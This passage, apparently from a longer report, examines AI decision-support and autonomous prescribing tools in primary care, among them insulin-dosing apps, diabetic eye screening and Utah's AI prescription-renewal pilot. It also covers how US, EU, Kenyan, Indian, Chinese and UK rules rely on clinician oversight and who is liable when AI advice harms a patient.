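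Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* explains that an LLM handles the conversation, but a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. Brey and colleagues favour this kind of hybrid for primary care.

In a hypothetical case, a doctor starts a patient on 10 units and allows the app to add 2 more every three days, up to 40, while the morning readings stay too high. The app could then raise the dose 15 times over 45 days without a clinician judging any individual increase. The doctor can follow the readings on a website and change the plan, but this depends on someone at the clinic checking the readings.

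A fixed algorithm does not protect the patient from a wrong input. If the patient says "one fifteen", the app may record 150 and calculate the dose for that reading. The app limits how much the dose can change at once, which reduces the harm from a single mistake. A glucose meter that sends its readings directly to the app would avoid this error.

UpDoc records symptoms but does not diagnose them. If a patient reports a symptom that the doctor's plan does not cover, the app stops giving doses and tells the patient to seek medical attention, according to the company's summary, which the FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter. This rule is sensible if the patient can reach a clinic.

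The FDA's decision summary lists clinical studies as "Not applicable". The agency cleared UpDoc because it was similar enough to d-Nav, an earlier insulin app, and because the company supplied software documentation and tests of whether people could use it safely. Some clinical evidence supports the general approach. Digital Health Insights cites a 2023 trial in which patients reached the right insulin dose sooner and had better glucose control than with standard care. But UpDoc was founded three months after that trial, so the trial presumably tested a forerunner of the cleared app.

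### Eye screening without a specialist

Software for diabetic eye screening makes a single, narrower decision. The FDA authorised the first such system, IDx-DR, in 2018. Clinic staff photograph the patient's retinas, and the software recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months. No specialist has to read the photographs first. In the primary care trial that supported the authorisation, the software detected about 87% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90% of the others.

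If 100 of 1,000 patients had the disease, the software would refer 87 of them and miss 13. It would also refer about 90 patients without it. The specialist would catch those 90 mistakes, but the 13 missed patients would go home and not have their eyes checked again for a year, unless their sight got worse or the clinician had another reason to refer them.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In Utah, an AI system from Doctronic decides whether to renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The state announced the pilot in January 2026. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is, despite its title, the contract that both sides signed in October 2025. It allows 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of drugs on an approved list, which excludes controlled substances. The software cannot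 start a drug or change a dose.

The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software compares the photograph with a national prescription database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. If it finds no problem, it authorises the renewal; otherwise, it passes the case to a physician. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and send it back for review.

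The contract reduces the physician's role in three steps.

| Patients | Physician's review |
|---|---|
| First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| All later patients | A monthly sample of 5–10% of renewals |

The physician signs off on renewals only in the first step. In the other two, the physician audits renewals after the patient may have started taking the renewed medication. The contract lists what the company must measure before and after each change, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but it sets no minimum score.

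Moving on after 250 patients is also early. Even if none of them came to serious harm, as a rule of thumb the true rate could be as high as 3 in 250, or 1.2%. If none of the full 1,250 patients did, the rate could still be as high as about 1 in 400.

Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reports that a physician still had to approve every renewal as of October 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the physician did not agree, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved of the renewal in 97% of cases.

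That 97% makes the software look better than a fair comparison would. The second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the extra review could only raise the approval rate. Of 1,000 recommended renewals, the first physician would accept 910. If a second physician reviewed those 910 and questioned 9% of them, another 82 would be in doubt.

If renewals did not need a physician's approval, about 90 of those 1,000 would reach the pharmacy even though one physician would have wanted more information. For 30 of them, two physicians would have wanted more information. A 10% sample would include about nine of the 90 and three of the 30, probably after the patients had begun taking the tablets.

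According to slides from the State of Utah, disagreements between physicians and the AI generally carried mild risk, and physicians agreed with the AI about as often as with each other. But the physicians work for Doctronic and the sample is small. The state has started an independent evaluation.

The software also has little information about the patient's current condition beyond what the patient reports. Naproxen was on the original list of drugs. If the woman in Kano with the bad joint had asked to renew it, her blood pressure of 163/107 would have affected the decision only if someone had measured it recently and she had mentioned it. The list also included apixaban, a blood thinner, and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and a forgotten test can matter a great deal for drugs like these.

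In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards, and called for the pilot to be suspended immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) pointed out that a physician was reviewing every renewal, which was a fair answer only for the first 250 patients.

The state kept the pilot and has since gone further. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes an app from Nolla Health that examines photographs of a patient's face and chooses among eight acne creams and gels. A physician checks the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance, the next 400 patients' afterwards, and then at least 10% each month. Each prescription carries a clinician's name, even when no clinician chose the drug. The drugs are safer than many of Doctronic's, but no clinician has made the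 original diagnosis.

### Where no doctor is available

The best argument for these arrangements is that many patients would otherwise wait a long time for care or go without it. A patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets may have a stroke while waiting for an appointment. All but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care physicians in at least part of the county, according to Doctronic's proposal to the state. When the state announced further pilots in October 2026, Dan Liljenquist of Intermountain Health, a large hospital group, said that up to 40% of today's providers may retire by 2035 (KPCW, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026).

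But software should be compared with the care patients could otherwise get. Doctronic already sold $39 video visits with physicians and had more than 100 physicians in Utah, so a patient with an internet connection and $39 could have a short video call instead of an AI renewal. The argument for software is stronger for a Rwandan community health worker with no one to ask. In the study by Rutunda and colleagues, experts rated all five LLMs' answers above those of local general practitioners and nurses, though they seemed to favour the LLMs' longer, more structured replies. If that advantage is real, requiring a local clinician to approve each answer could delay care and sometimes make the answer worse.

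All of these arrangements still need a doctor for difficult cases. Doctronic's software passed 28% of requests to a physician. UpDoc stops and sends the patient for medical attention, and the eye screening is useful only if the patient can see a specialist. In the Cambodian and Rwandan trials, referrals often failed because staff did not make them or families did not go. A limit that makes software safe in Salt Lake City may therefore leave a patient in a remote village without treatment.

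Rajiva Gupta, a hospital physician in Gurgaon, supports limited autonomy like UpDoc's but warns in the Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* that India must avoid AI-only care for people who cannot afford a doctor. Once a cheap substitute exists, a government may feel less pressure to train and pay clinicians for poor districts. Trials of the software cannot test this political prediction.

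There is also pressure to relax the limits. Doctronic's reviewers considered 31% of the software's referrals to them "overly cautious", and Adam Oskowitz, one of the company's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more cases. This would save patients and physicians time. It would also mean that the software approved some cases that a physician now always sees, and after the first 1,250 patients, a physician sees at most one in ten of the cases it approves.

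## What regulators require of makers, clinics and clinicians

In the United States, a company can sell some decision support without the FDA's permission because a clinician can review the advice. In the European Union, software giving the same advice would usually need certification as a medical device, and its maker and the clinic would both have to help the clinician oversee it. Kenya, India, China and the United Kingdom have other arrangements. None of these systems requires clinicians to catch a minimum share of wrong advice.

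### The American exemption

Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which removed certain software from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that law. This guidance does not bind anyone, but it shows makers which products the agency is likely to pursue. The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced one issued only three weeks earlier. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the text, gives four conditions, and exempt software must meet them all:

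- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory instruments or sensors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a healthcare professional, or gives them recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables that professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that the maker does not intend them to rely primarily on the software.

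The first two conditions are about the data. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor counts as a pattern, so software that analyses the stream is a device. The third condition excludes software that advises patients directly.

The table applies the conditions to software from earlier sections. The FDA has authorised the eye screening software and UpDoc as devices, while the other entries are inferences from the guidance.

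| Function | Probable status in the United States | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EDAM's antibiotic advice for a stable patient | Exempt, or a device that the FDA leaves alone | It uses symptoms and single test results, and the maker can show the rule |
| EDAM's advice to send a patient to hospital at once | Device | The decision is urgent |
| AI Consult's suggestion of iron tests | Uncertain | The clinician can check the facts but cannot trace how the model reached its advice |
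| Eye screening from photographs | Device | The software analyses a medical image |
| UpDoc's insulin instructions | Device | The advice goes to the patient |

As the two entries for EDAM show, one product can contain both exempt functions and device functions.

### Single answers and urgent decisions

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA's 2022 guidance drew criticism. One difficulty was how to treat software that gives a single answer. The FDA still holds that software giving a specific instruction fails the third condition, because it directs the clinician's judgement instead of supporting it. But under the 2026 guidance, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of the FDA's examples is software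 that recommends a specific antibiotic after considering the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

The maker has to judge in advance when only one option is appropriate, and the FDA may never examine that judgement. But requiring a list of options would not necessarily protect patients better, because in the experiment with American radiologists, a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice.

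The FDA's leniency also depends on urgency. It can cover software that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke, but not software that predicts such an event in the next 24 hours. The FDA reasons that a clinician who must act quickly is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. According to the National Law Review, the 2026 revision removed most of the language that made software for urgent decisions automatically fail the third condition. But the agency now considers urgency, along with the software's level of automation, under the fourth condition.

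Primary care software is hard to classify as urgent or non-urgent. AI Consult, for example, checks the notes of an adult with a cold and of an infant with low blood oxygen in the same way. Even when nobody is in danger, a rural nurse with under seven minutes per patient has little time to review advice. In one of the FDA's examples of exempt software, the maker expects the clinician to have enough time and training to understand the guidelines behind the advice. In its guidance, the FDA does not ask the maker to check whether clinicians have that time and training.

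### Reviewing the basis of the advice

To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that makers state who should use the software, for which patients and with what information. They should also describe in plain language how they developed and tested it, and on what data, so that clinicians can judge whether the results apply to their patients. The output should show the relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected values. Makers may use other methods if these also let the clinician review the basis for the advice independently.

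A rule-based algorithm can meet these recommendations fairly easily. For example, EDAM could display the CRP result, the cut-off and the guideline behind it. The recommendations are harder for an LLM to meet. The reasons AI Consult gives may not reflect how the model chose its alerts. Penda also could not fully describe the data behind GPT-4o, because OpenAI has not published it. Penda could publish the tool's error rates at its own clinics, which would be more informative to a clinician than a list of training data, but it is unclear from the guidance whether that would be enough.

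Even a complete explanation of the software's advice cannot reveal a sign the clinician overlooked, such as a child's stiff neck, so a clinician could review the advice as the FDA intends and still miss meningitis.

The fourth condition depends on what the maker intends and what the software enables, not on what clinicians do with it. Makers can sell exempt software without first submitting it to the FDA, and the FDA says in its guidance only that they may need to test usability "in some cases". The exemption does not require clinics to measure how staff use the advice. The FDA discusses automation bias, including the danger of following incorrect advice, to explain why urgent decisions need more caution, but it does not ask makers of exempt software to measure this bias.

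Device status does not guarantee such a measurement either, since the FDA cleared UpDoc without a clinical study of the product.

### Medical devices in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Under its Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs at least in class IIa, even if a clinician makes the final decision. It moves to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. From class IIa upwards, an independent certification body has to assess the device before the maker can sell it.

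The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes the current test in Article 6. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess that device. An LLM that advises clinicians on diagnosis would therefore normally be high-risk. EDAM probably would not be, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. EDAM would still be a medical device, but the Act's duties on automation bias would not apply to it, even though health workers can also rely too much on a decision tree.

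Article 6 also exempts software that improves "the result of a previously completed human activity", but only for a separate list of uses, which includes recruitment and credit scoring. A maker could not use this exemption to avoid the duties for a medical device, even though AI Consult's check of a plan the clinician has already made seems to fit the wording.

### Duties under the AI Act

| Article | Who | What they must do |
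|---|---|---|
| 9 | Maker | Identify foreseeable risks, including misuse, and test the software before sale |
| 13 | Maker | Tell clinics how accurate the software is, what could make it unsafe and how to oversee it |
| 14 | Maker | Design the software so that people can oversee it effectively |
| 26 | Clinic | Give the job of oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority and support |
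| 26 | Clinic | Monitor the software, report serious incidents, and keep its logs for at least six months |

These articles place no separate duty on individual clinicians, who carry out the oversight that the clinic assigns them. A general practitioner who runs a practice alone would also have the clinic's duties.

Under Article 14, the maker must enable the people overseeing the software to understand its limits, interpret its output, reject its advice, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. The easiest way to meet the awareness requirement would be a warning on the screen or a page in the manual. Flawed advice led to worse diagnoses even among the trained physicians in Lahore, so requiring awareness is a weak way to catch errors. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the legal consequences of naming the bias in the Act and conclude that effective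 safeguards will need more research on how people work with AI.

Whether the maker has to show that oversight works depends on how regulators read the Act. The maker must test that the software meets the Act's requirements and keep documents showing that it does. One requirement is that people can oversee the software "effectively", so a strict regulator could ask for an experiment with planted errors. But the Act does not define effective oversight or give a way to measure it, so a maker might argue that a clear explanation and a button to reject the advice are enough. Technical standards could settle the question, but they are late.

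The Act is more specific about some other uses of AI. When software identifies a person remotely from their face or another physical feature, at least two competent people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it. A clinician, however, can prescribe a drug on software's advice without a second clinician checking the decision. Requiring two clinicians in every consultation would be impractical, and impossible for many rural clinics.

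### What a European clinic would have to do

A clinic must follow the maker's instructions and ensure that the information it enters is relevant to the software's purpose. If the clinic has reason to think that the software presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, the clinic must stop using it and inform the maker and the authorities.

For everyday care, the most important duty in Article 26 may be to give overseers the "necessary support". A nurse might have the training to question the advice and the authority to reject it, but no time to do either. Article 26 does not mention time, so an inspector would have to treat time as part of support. A clinic could reasonably reply that it cannot lengthen every visit.

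The 2026 amendments also softened a general duty to train staff. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, organisations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee any particular level of it. Clinics will still have to choose people with the necessary competence to oversee high-risk software.

The logs are a promising source of evidence, but the Act does not require them to record what the clinician planned before seeing the advice. Without that plan, a clinic cannot work out how often the advice corrected or misled its staff, so it could meet its duty to keep logs and still be unable to measure oversight.

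Clinics that build their own tools would have more duties. Under Article 25, an organisation that changes the purpose of a general AI system in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the maker's duties. Penda wrote the prompt and built GPT-4o into its record system, so if it ran clinics in the EU, it would probably have to meet the maker's duties as well as the clinic's. It would also need a written agreement with OpenAI specifying the information and technical help OpenAI would provide.

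### Later dates and older software

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed these duties. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Those for high-risk uses on the separate list, such as recruitment, start earlier, on 2 December 2027. The EU says it postponed the duties because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready, which would have made compliance much more expensive. Medical device law continues to apply in the meantime.

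If a maker has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline, it can go on selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Replacing the underlying LLM would probably count as a significant change, but it is less clear whether a smaller change, such as rewriting a prompt, would. The rule could discourage makers from improving older products, because an improved version might have to meet all the new duties.

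The European Commission can also limit some duties where device law already protects patients at least as well, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify which ones. This power covers the maker's duties in Articles 9 and 14 but not the clinic's in Article 26. If the Commission used this power broadly, device law would have to set more of the maker's oversight duties.

### Kenya

Before the randomised trial of AI Consult, Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board, which regulates medical devices, decided that the software was outside its scope, for reasons that Agweyu and colleagues do not give. Penda therefore needed no permission from the board, and neither Penda nor OpenAI had to show it how well clinicians could catch wrong advice.

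An ethics committee, two counties and the national research commission approved the trial, and the researchers had to follow Kenya's data protection law. They reported serious events within 48 hours to an independent safety board, which could recommend stopping the trial. These checks applied because the project was research, so a clinic using the same software in routine care would not automatically have a safety board.

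Agweyu and colleagues explain that they set no formal rules for stopping the trial early on the basis of its results, because the software advised clinicians instead of managing patients automatically. The safety board could still act on a safety concern. Here too, however, the presence of a clinician reduced the formal requirements before anyone knew how well clinicians would filter the advice.

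### India and China

India's 2020 Telemedicine Practice Guidelines bar AI platforms from counselling patients or prescribing medicines. Software may assist a registered doctor with assessment, diagnosis and treatment, but the doctor must give the final advice or prescription directly to the patient. The guidelines are compatible with eSanjeevani but would rule out Doctronic's plan in Utah to renew prescriptions before any doctor sees them.

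If a platform breaks the Indian guidelines, doctors may be banned from using it. But the guidelines do not require the platform or the doctor to show that the doctor examined the software's suggestion. A doctor who accepts the first diagnosis on the list and then speaks to the patient meets the rule, as does one who reads the form and questions the health worker.

China's 2022 national rules on internet-based care are stricter about how prescriptions are written. The doctor who sees the patient must write the prescription personally, online providers may not use AI to generate prescriptions automatically, and AI may not replace the doctor in the consultation. The rules clearly cover software that prescribes by itself, but they are harder to apply when software proposes a drug and dose and the doctor enters the same ones a few seconds later. The doctor has then formally written the prescription,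 and an inspector who saw only the final record could not tell how much thought went into it.

Both countries' rules ensure that a qualified person makes the decision, so patients can know whom to question about it. The rules don't establish whether that person catches mistakes. They can also restrict care where no doctor is available, because software isn't allowed to make the decision instead, even for a simple renewal.

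### General practice in the United Kingdom

The UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, normally treats decision support software as a device if it applies automated reasoning to a patient's data, even a simple calculation. Software that only displays reference information may be exempt because it leaves the reasoning to the clinician. In the United States, by contrast, software can do much of the reasoning and still be exempt if the clinician can review it.

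In England, the National Health Service also has two clinical safety standards. DCB0129 applies to makers, and DCB0160 to the organisations that use the software, including general practices. Both the maker and the organisation must list the ways the software could harm patients, decide how to reduce those risks, and set out the evidence in a safety case. A clinical safety officer, who is a clinician trained in risk management, must approve the work.

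These standards come closest to requiring evidence about oversight from the people who use the software. A practice could list "the GP accepts an unsafe drug suggestion" as a hazard and "the GP reviews every suggestion" as the control. Its safety officer should then ask what reason there is to believe that the control works. But the standards don't specify what share of unsafe suggestions the GP must catch, and a small practice is unlikely to have its own data. It may have to rely on the maker's safety case, in which the maker may have assumed that the GP will review the advice.

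### The ability that the rules assume

Critics can argue that such rules treat clinician review as a safeguard without knowing how strong it is. The results from Kano and Lahore give them grounds for doubt. If h is the share of replies with harmful advice and c is the share of that advice that clinicians reject, the share of visits in which harmful advice affects the plan is

h × (1 − c).

At Penda in 2024, 7.8% of visits with advice included harmful advice. A maker that assumed clinicians would reject 90% of harmful advice would expect them to act on it in about 8 of every 1,000 visits with advice. Penda's clinicians did not act on 42% of it, which gives about 45 in 1,000. That is probably an overestimate, but a safety case based on 8 in 1,000 could be wrong by a factor of more than five. No rule described here specifically requires the maker to check the rejection rate it assumes.

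Regulators still have reasons to keep the clinician's role. Clinicians have information that the software lacks, such as how ill a child looks or whether the family can reach a hospital, and the FDA's guidance describes them combining such information with the software's recommendation. The agency must also apply the exemption that Congress wrote, whatever it thinks of the evidence.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight partly to reduce the risks that remain after the maker has met the Act's other requirements, including those on accuracy and testing. Under that arrangement, even a clinician who catches only 40% of harmful advice is a useful additional safeguard. The same clinician is much less reassuring under the American exemption, where the chance to review the advice is part of the reason no regulator examines the software before sale.

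Requiring stricter proof would also have drawbacks. Penda's reviewers had safety concerns about 37% of the notes that clinicians wrote before seeing any advice. If a regulator delayed useful software until its maker had completed a large trial, patients would continue to suffer from those mistakes. A small clinic network might never be able to afford the trial, even if the software cost only a few cents per patient.

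A test with planted errors in written cases would be much cheaper than a trial, but it would have to be large enough to estimate how often clinicians miss errors. If 15 clinicians each saw one planted error and all of them caught it, the true miss rate could still be as high as 18%. A test with 100 planted errors would be precise enough to show that a safety case was wrong if it assumed clinicians caught 90% of errors when they really caught closer to 40%. Clinicians also behave differently when they know they are being tested, so the clinic would still need to review a random sample of real visits after it started using the software.

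## Who is liable when advice and decision were wrong

If wrong advice from the software harms a patient, a court may have to decide who pays. In an invented case, a woman of 58 comes to a private clinic in Nairobi with a painful knee and mentions that she had a stomach ulcer two years ago. The clinical officer notes the ulcer and plans paracetamol. The software recommends ibuprofen, so he prescribes that instead. Five days later she goes into hospital with a bleeding ulcer. Ibuprofen can cause such bleeding, and clinicians normally avoid it in patients who have had an ulcer.

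No court appears to have ruled on a negligence claim against a clinician who followed wrong advice from an LLM. *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a notice from the London barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court, says that few AI cases of any kind have reached the English courts. There have been more court cases about older software. HIT Consultant, a trade site, mentions a 2024 analysis of 51 cases about injuries linked to software, including errors in decision support. For LLMs, lawyers mostly have to reason from cases that did not involve AI.

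In one such case, a six-year-old boy died in hospital in Nakuru, Kenya, in 2008. Kenya Law's *BJC v Mochache & another* (2025), a Court of Appeal judgment, describes how one doctor prescribed an antibiotic and another replaced it with a different one, at an adult dose, without recording why. The boy's mother noticed that the medicine had changed colour and questioned the nurse, who said that doctors sometimes change medicines and gave the injection. The High Court dismissed the mother's claim in 2016, but the Court of Appeal reversed that decision and ordered the hospital to pay 1.59 million shillings (about US$12,000), as The Standard's *Hospital to pay Sh1.5m for dose that killed child* reports.

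The nurse in Nakuru, like the clinical officer in the ibuprofen case, followed a wrong instruction despite a reason to doubt it. But the nurse's instruction came from a doctor on the hospital's staff, so the hospital was liable for both of them. The woman's claim is harder because software is not an employee.

### The claim against the clinical officer

To win compensation from the clinical officer, the woman must show that he owed her a duty of care, that his treatment fell below the required standard, and that this caused her injury. The duty is easy to show because it begins when a health professional agrees to treat a patient.

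The standard of care comes from *Bolam*, a 1957 English case that Kenyan courts also apply. Courts compare the clinician's conduct with what ordinarily skilled practitioners would do if they acted reasonably and in line with their training and professional rules. An error of judgement is not negligent if a responsible body of practitioners would have made the same decision. In the later case of *Bolitho*, the English courts added that the practitioners' opinion must stand up to logical analysis.

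Expert witnesses would probably testify that any competent clinical officer knows not to give ibuprofen to someone with a recent ulcer. If so, the software's advice would be a poor excuse. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, sets out how existing English law applies to AI. It is guidance from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, and does not bind any court. The law firm Clyde & Co explains what the guidance means for healthcare in *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). The firm writes that a professional who does not understand a tool, or does not properly oversee its output, risks a finding of negligence.

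The result changes if the error was harder to spot. Suppose the software had recommended a drug that interacts with one of the woman's other medicines, and few clinical officers would know of the interaction. The clinical officer could argue that it was reasonable to rely on a tool that his employer had tested and that was usually right. If the court agreed, he would not have been negligent and the claim against him would fail. She would then have to claim against the software's maker, and such claims are usually harder to prove. Patients may therefore be least likely to receive compensation for the mistakes that clinicians are least able to catch.

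The woman must also show that the ibuprofen probably caused the bleed, since people with past ulcers sometimes bleed without it. If a drug multiplies the risk by R, the chance that it caused a particular bleed is roughly

(R − 1) / R.

If a drug quadruples the risk of an injury, the chance that it caused the claimant's injury is 75%, which is more than the 50% a court normally requires. If the drug raised the risk by only half, the chance would be 33%, and the claimant would probably lose even if the prescription was careless. The English statement leaves room for a more generous approach, in which the claimant shows that the negligence materially contributed to the damage.

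Clinicians can also be negligent for ignoring software. In the statement's example, a radiologist might face criticism for not using an AI system that is effective at finding tumours. For now, a court seems unlikely to criticise a primary care clinician for not using an LLM, because the effect on patients in the Kenyan trial was unclear.

### The claim against the clinic

If the clinical officer was negligent, the clinic that employs him is normally liable too, even if it did nothing wrong. This vicarious liability helps the patient because a clinic is more likely than a clinical officer to have money or insurance.

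However, an employer can be vicariously liable for staff who misuse AI but not for the AI itself, which is not a legal person (Mandagere, 2026, *You could be liable for not using AI*). If the clinical officer acted reasonably, the patient needs another basis for a claim.

She could claim that the clinic itself was careless, for example because it chose an unsuitable tool, did not train its staff or ignored repeated reports of bad drug advice. In England, a National Health Service (NHS) Trust also has a duty to patients that it cannot pass to anyone else. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) notes that a Trust cannot escape liability by blaming a supplier's defective diagnostic tool. Kenyan courts have not yet had to decide this question, but they might reason the same way.

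A clinic that measures its software's mistakes creates evidence against itself. If its managers do nothing after learning that staff act on most of the harmful suggestions, a patient's lawyer will want the figures. A clinic that never measured the mistakes would not have this evidence, but failing to measure them might itself be careless.

### The claim against the software's maker

A patient can sue the software's maker for negligence, but she would need to find out what its engineers did and show that their work was careless. Under product liability, she has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that the maker was careless.

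In the United Kingdom, a product liability claim may not be available when a clinic buys software without hardware. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 was written for physical goods, so a scanner with built-in AI might count as a product while a chatbot would not. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, plans to consult on changing the definition of a product.

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) changes product liability law by treating software, including AI, as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products put on the market or into service from that date. In September, Baird (2026) found that three of the 27 states had passed their national laws and twelve more had drafts. Earlier products stay under the old rules, so two patients with the same injury could have different rights depending on when the software went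 on sale.

The directive also makes it easier to prove a claim. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the maker refuses or if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules. Those rules could include the oversight duties in the AI Act once those duties apply. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.

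Even so, one wrong answer may not make an LLM defective. The legal test is whether the product is as safe as people are entitled to expect, and a maker could argue that nobody expects an LLM to be right every time. The woman with the ulcer has a fairly good answer to that argument, because the ulcer was in the notes and a simple rule that checked each suggested drug against the patient's history would have stopped the recommendation. A subtler misdiagnosis would be harder to call a defect if no safer design were obvious.

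It may also be unclear who the maker is. Under the directive, an organisation that develops a product for its own use can count as a manufacturer, so a European clinic that built its own tool, as Penda did, might face claims as both employer and maker. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that, according to the English statement, developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harm they could not foresee. OpenAI would struggle to use that argument about AI Consult, because it had helped to study the tool.

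American courts have hesitated to apply product liability to healthcare software, largely because a clinician makes the final decision. Software makers may also rely on the learned intermediary doctrine, under which a drug company meets its duty to warn patients by warning the prescriber. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, think the doctrine may protect makers whose software advises clinicians, but not those whose software advises patients directly. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* (2026) objects that the doctrine assumes the doctor can evaluate the product's risks, whereas a busy clinician is less able than the developer to detect a fluent but invented explanation.

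FDA clearance might not protect a maker either. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court let patients sue over a pacemaker cleared through the same process as the UpDoc insulin app, because the process had assessed the pacemaker's similarity to earlier devices and not its safety.

The recent American lawsuits involve chatbots that people used directly. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court held in May 2025 that a chatbot could be a product in a design claim, but the parties settled before any appeal. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* describes *Winters v. OpenAI*, which a San Francisco court has grouped with other suits over ChatGPT. Neither case establishes whether a clinic would be liable if its own clinician had approved the advice.

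### Contracts between makers and clinics

A lawyer told Medical Economics (2026) that many software contracts require a physician to sign off on the advice and broadly disclaim liability. The patient did not agree to these terms, so they do not normally stop her from suing. They mainly affect whether a clinic that has compensated her can recover any of the money from the software maker.

English law lets one party that is liable for an injury seek a contribution from another, but their contract may exclude this. Clyde & Co advise clinics to negotiate an indemnity, a promise by the supplier to cover certain losses. A large hospital group might get one, but a small clinic that accepts standard terms online probably won't.

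A cap on liability can have much the same effect as a disclaimer. For example, a supplier might limit its liability to one year's fees. At four US cents per patient, the price of the model in the Kenyan trial, the fees for 400,000 visits a year would be $16,000. That would cover the award in the Nakuru case, but less than half of the 4.35 million shillings (about $34,000) that a hospital and doctor were ordered to pay in a case reported in The Standard's *Hospital, doctor ordered to pay Sh4.35 million for misdiagnosis of child*.

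Some makers accept the risk themselves. Digital Diagnostics, which sells the eye screening system IDx-DR, carries malpractice insurance for it and takes responsibility for injuries the system causes. This is easier for the maker of a system with one narrow task and a known error rate than for the maker of an LLM that comments on any complaint. Clinics should check their own insurance, since Clyde & Co warn that many policies neither clearly cover nor exclude losses from AI-assisted decisions.

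### What the records can prove

| Claim against | What the patient must show | Records that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical officer | Treatment below the standard of care, which caused the injury | The ulcer in the notes, the original plan, the advice and the final prescription |
| Clinic | An employee's negligence, or the clinic's own carelessness | Training records, earlier complaints, checks on the tool's accuracy |
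| Maker | Carelessness, or a defect in the product, which caused the injury | Test results, known errors, the prompt and the model version |

The original plan is especially useful. If the clinic saved only the final note, the record would contain "ulcer" and "ibuprofen" but no mention of the software. Saving the plan and the reply as well would show that the clinical officer had chosen a safe drug before the software misled him. That would help a claim against the maker, but it would also show that he knew of a safer drug, which could count against him.

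Running the software again may not show what it originally recommended, because an LLM can answer the same question differently and the supplier may have withdrawn the model by the time of a trial. In the Nakuru case, more than 16 years passed between the boy's death and the appeal judgment, and even the paper notes were inconsistent about when the doctor had changed the drug. A clinic therefore needs to save each reply when it appears. If it loses or withholds evidence under its control, the court may assume that the evidence was unfavourable to the clinic, according to Berz (2026) in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*.

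Lawyers often advise clinicians to record why they followed or rejected the software. These notes would help a court, but they take time to write. If red alerts appeared in 35% of visits, as they did at Penda by the end of the 2025 study, a nurse who sees 70 patients a day would get about 25 of them. Spending 30 seconds explaining each response would add about 12 minutes to her day. She might also start pasting in the same standard phrase every time.

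Expert witnesses who read these records will know that the patient was harmed, and may therefore judge the clinician too harshly. The physicians who reviewed Penda's red alerts may also have been too harsh when they called most of the clinicians' responses unjustified.

### When good advice departs from usual care

In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) worked out the probable outcome under American malpractice law in eight situations. "Usual care" here means treatment that meets the current standard of care.

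| Software recommends | Right for this patient? | Physician | Outcome | Physician liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
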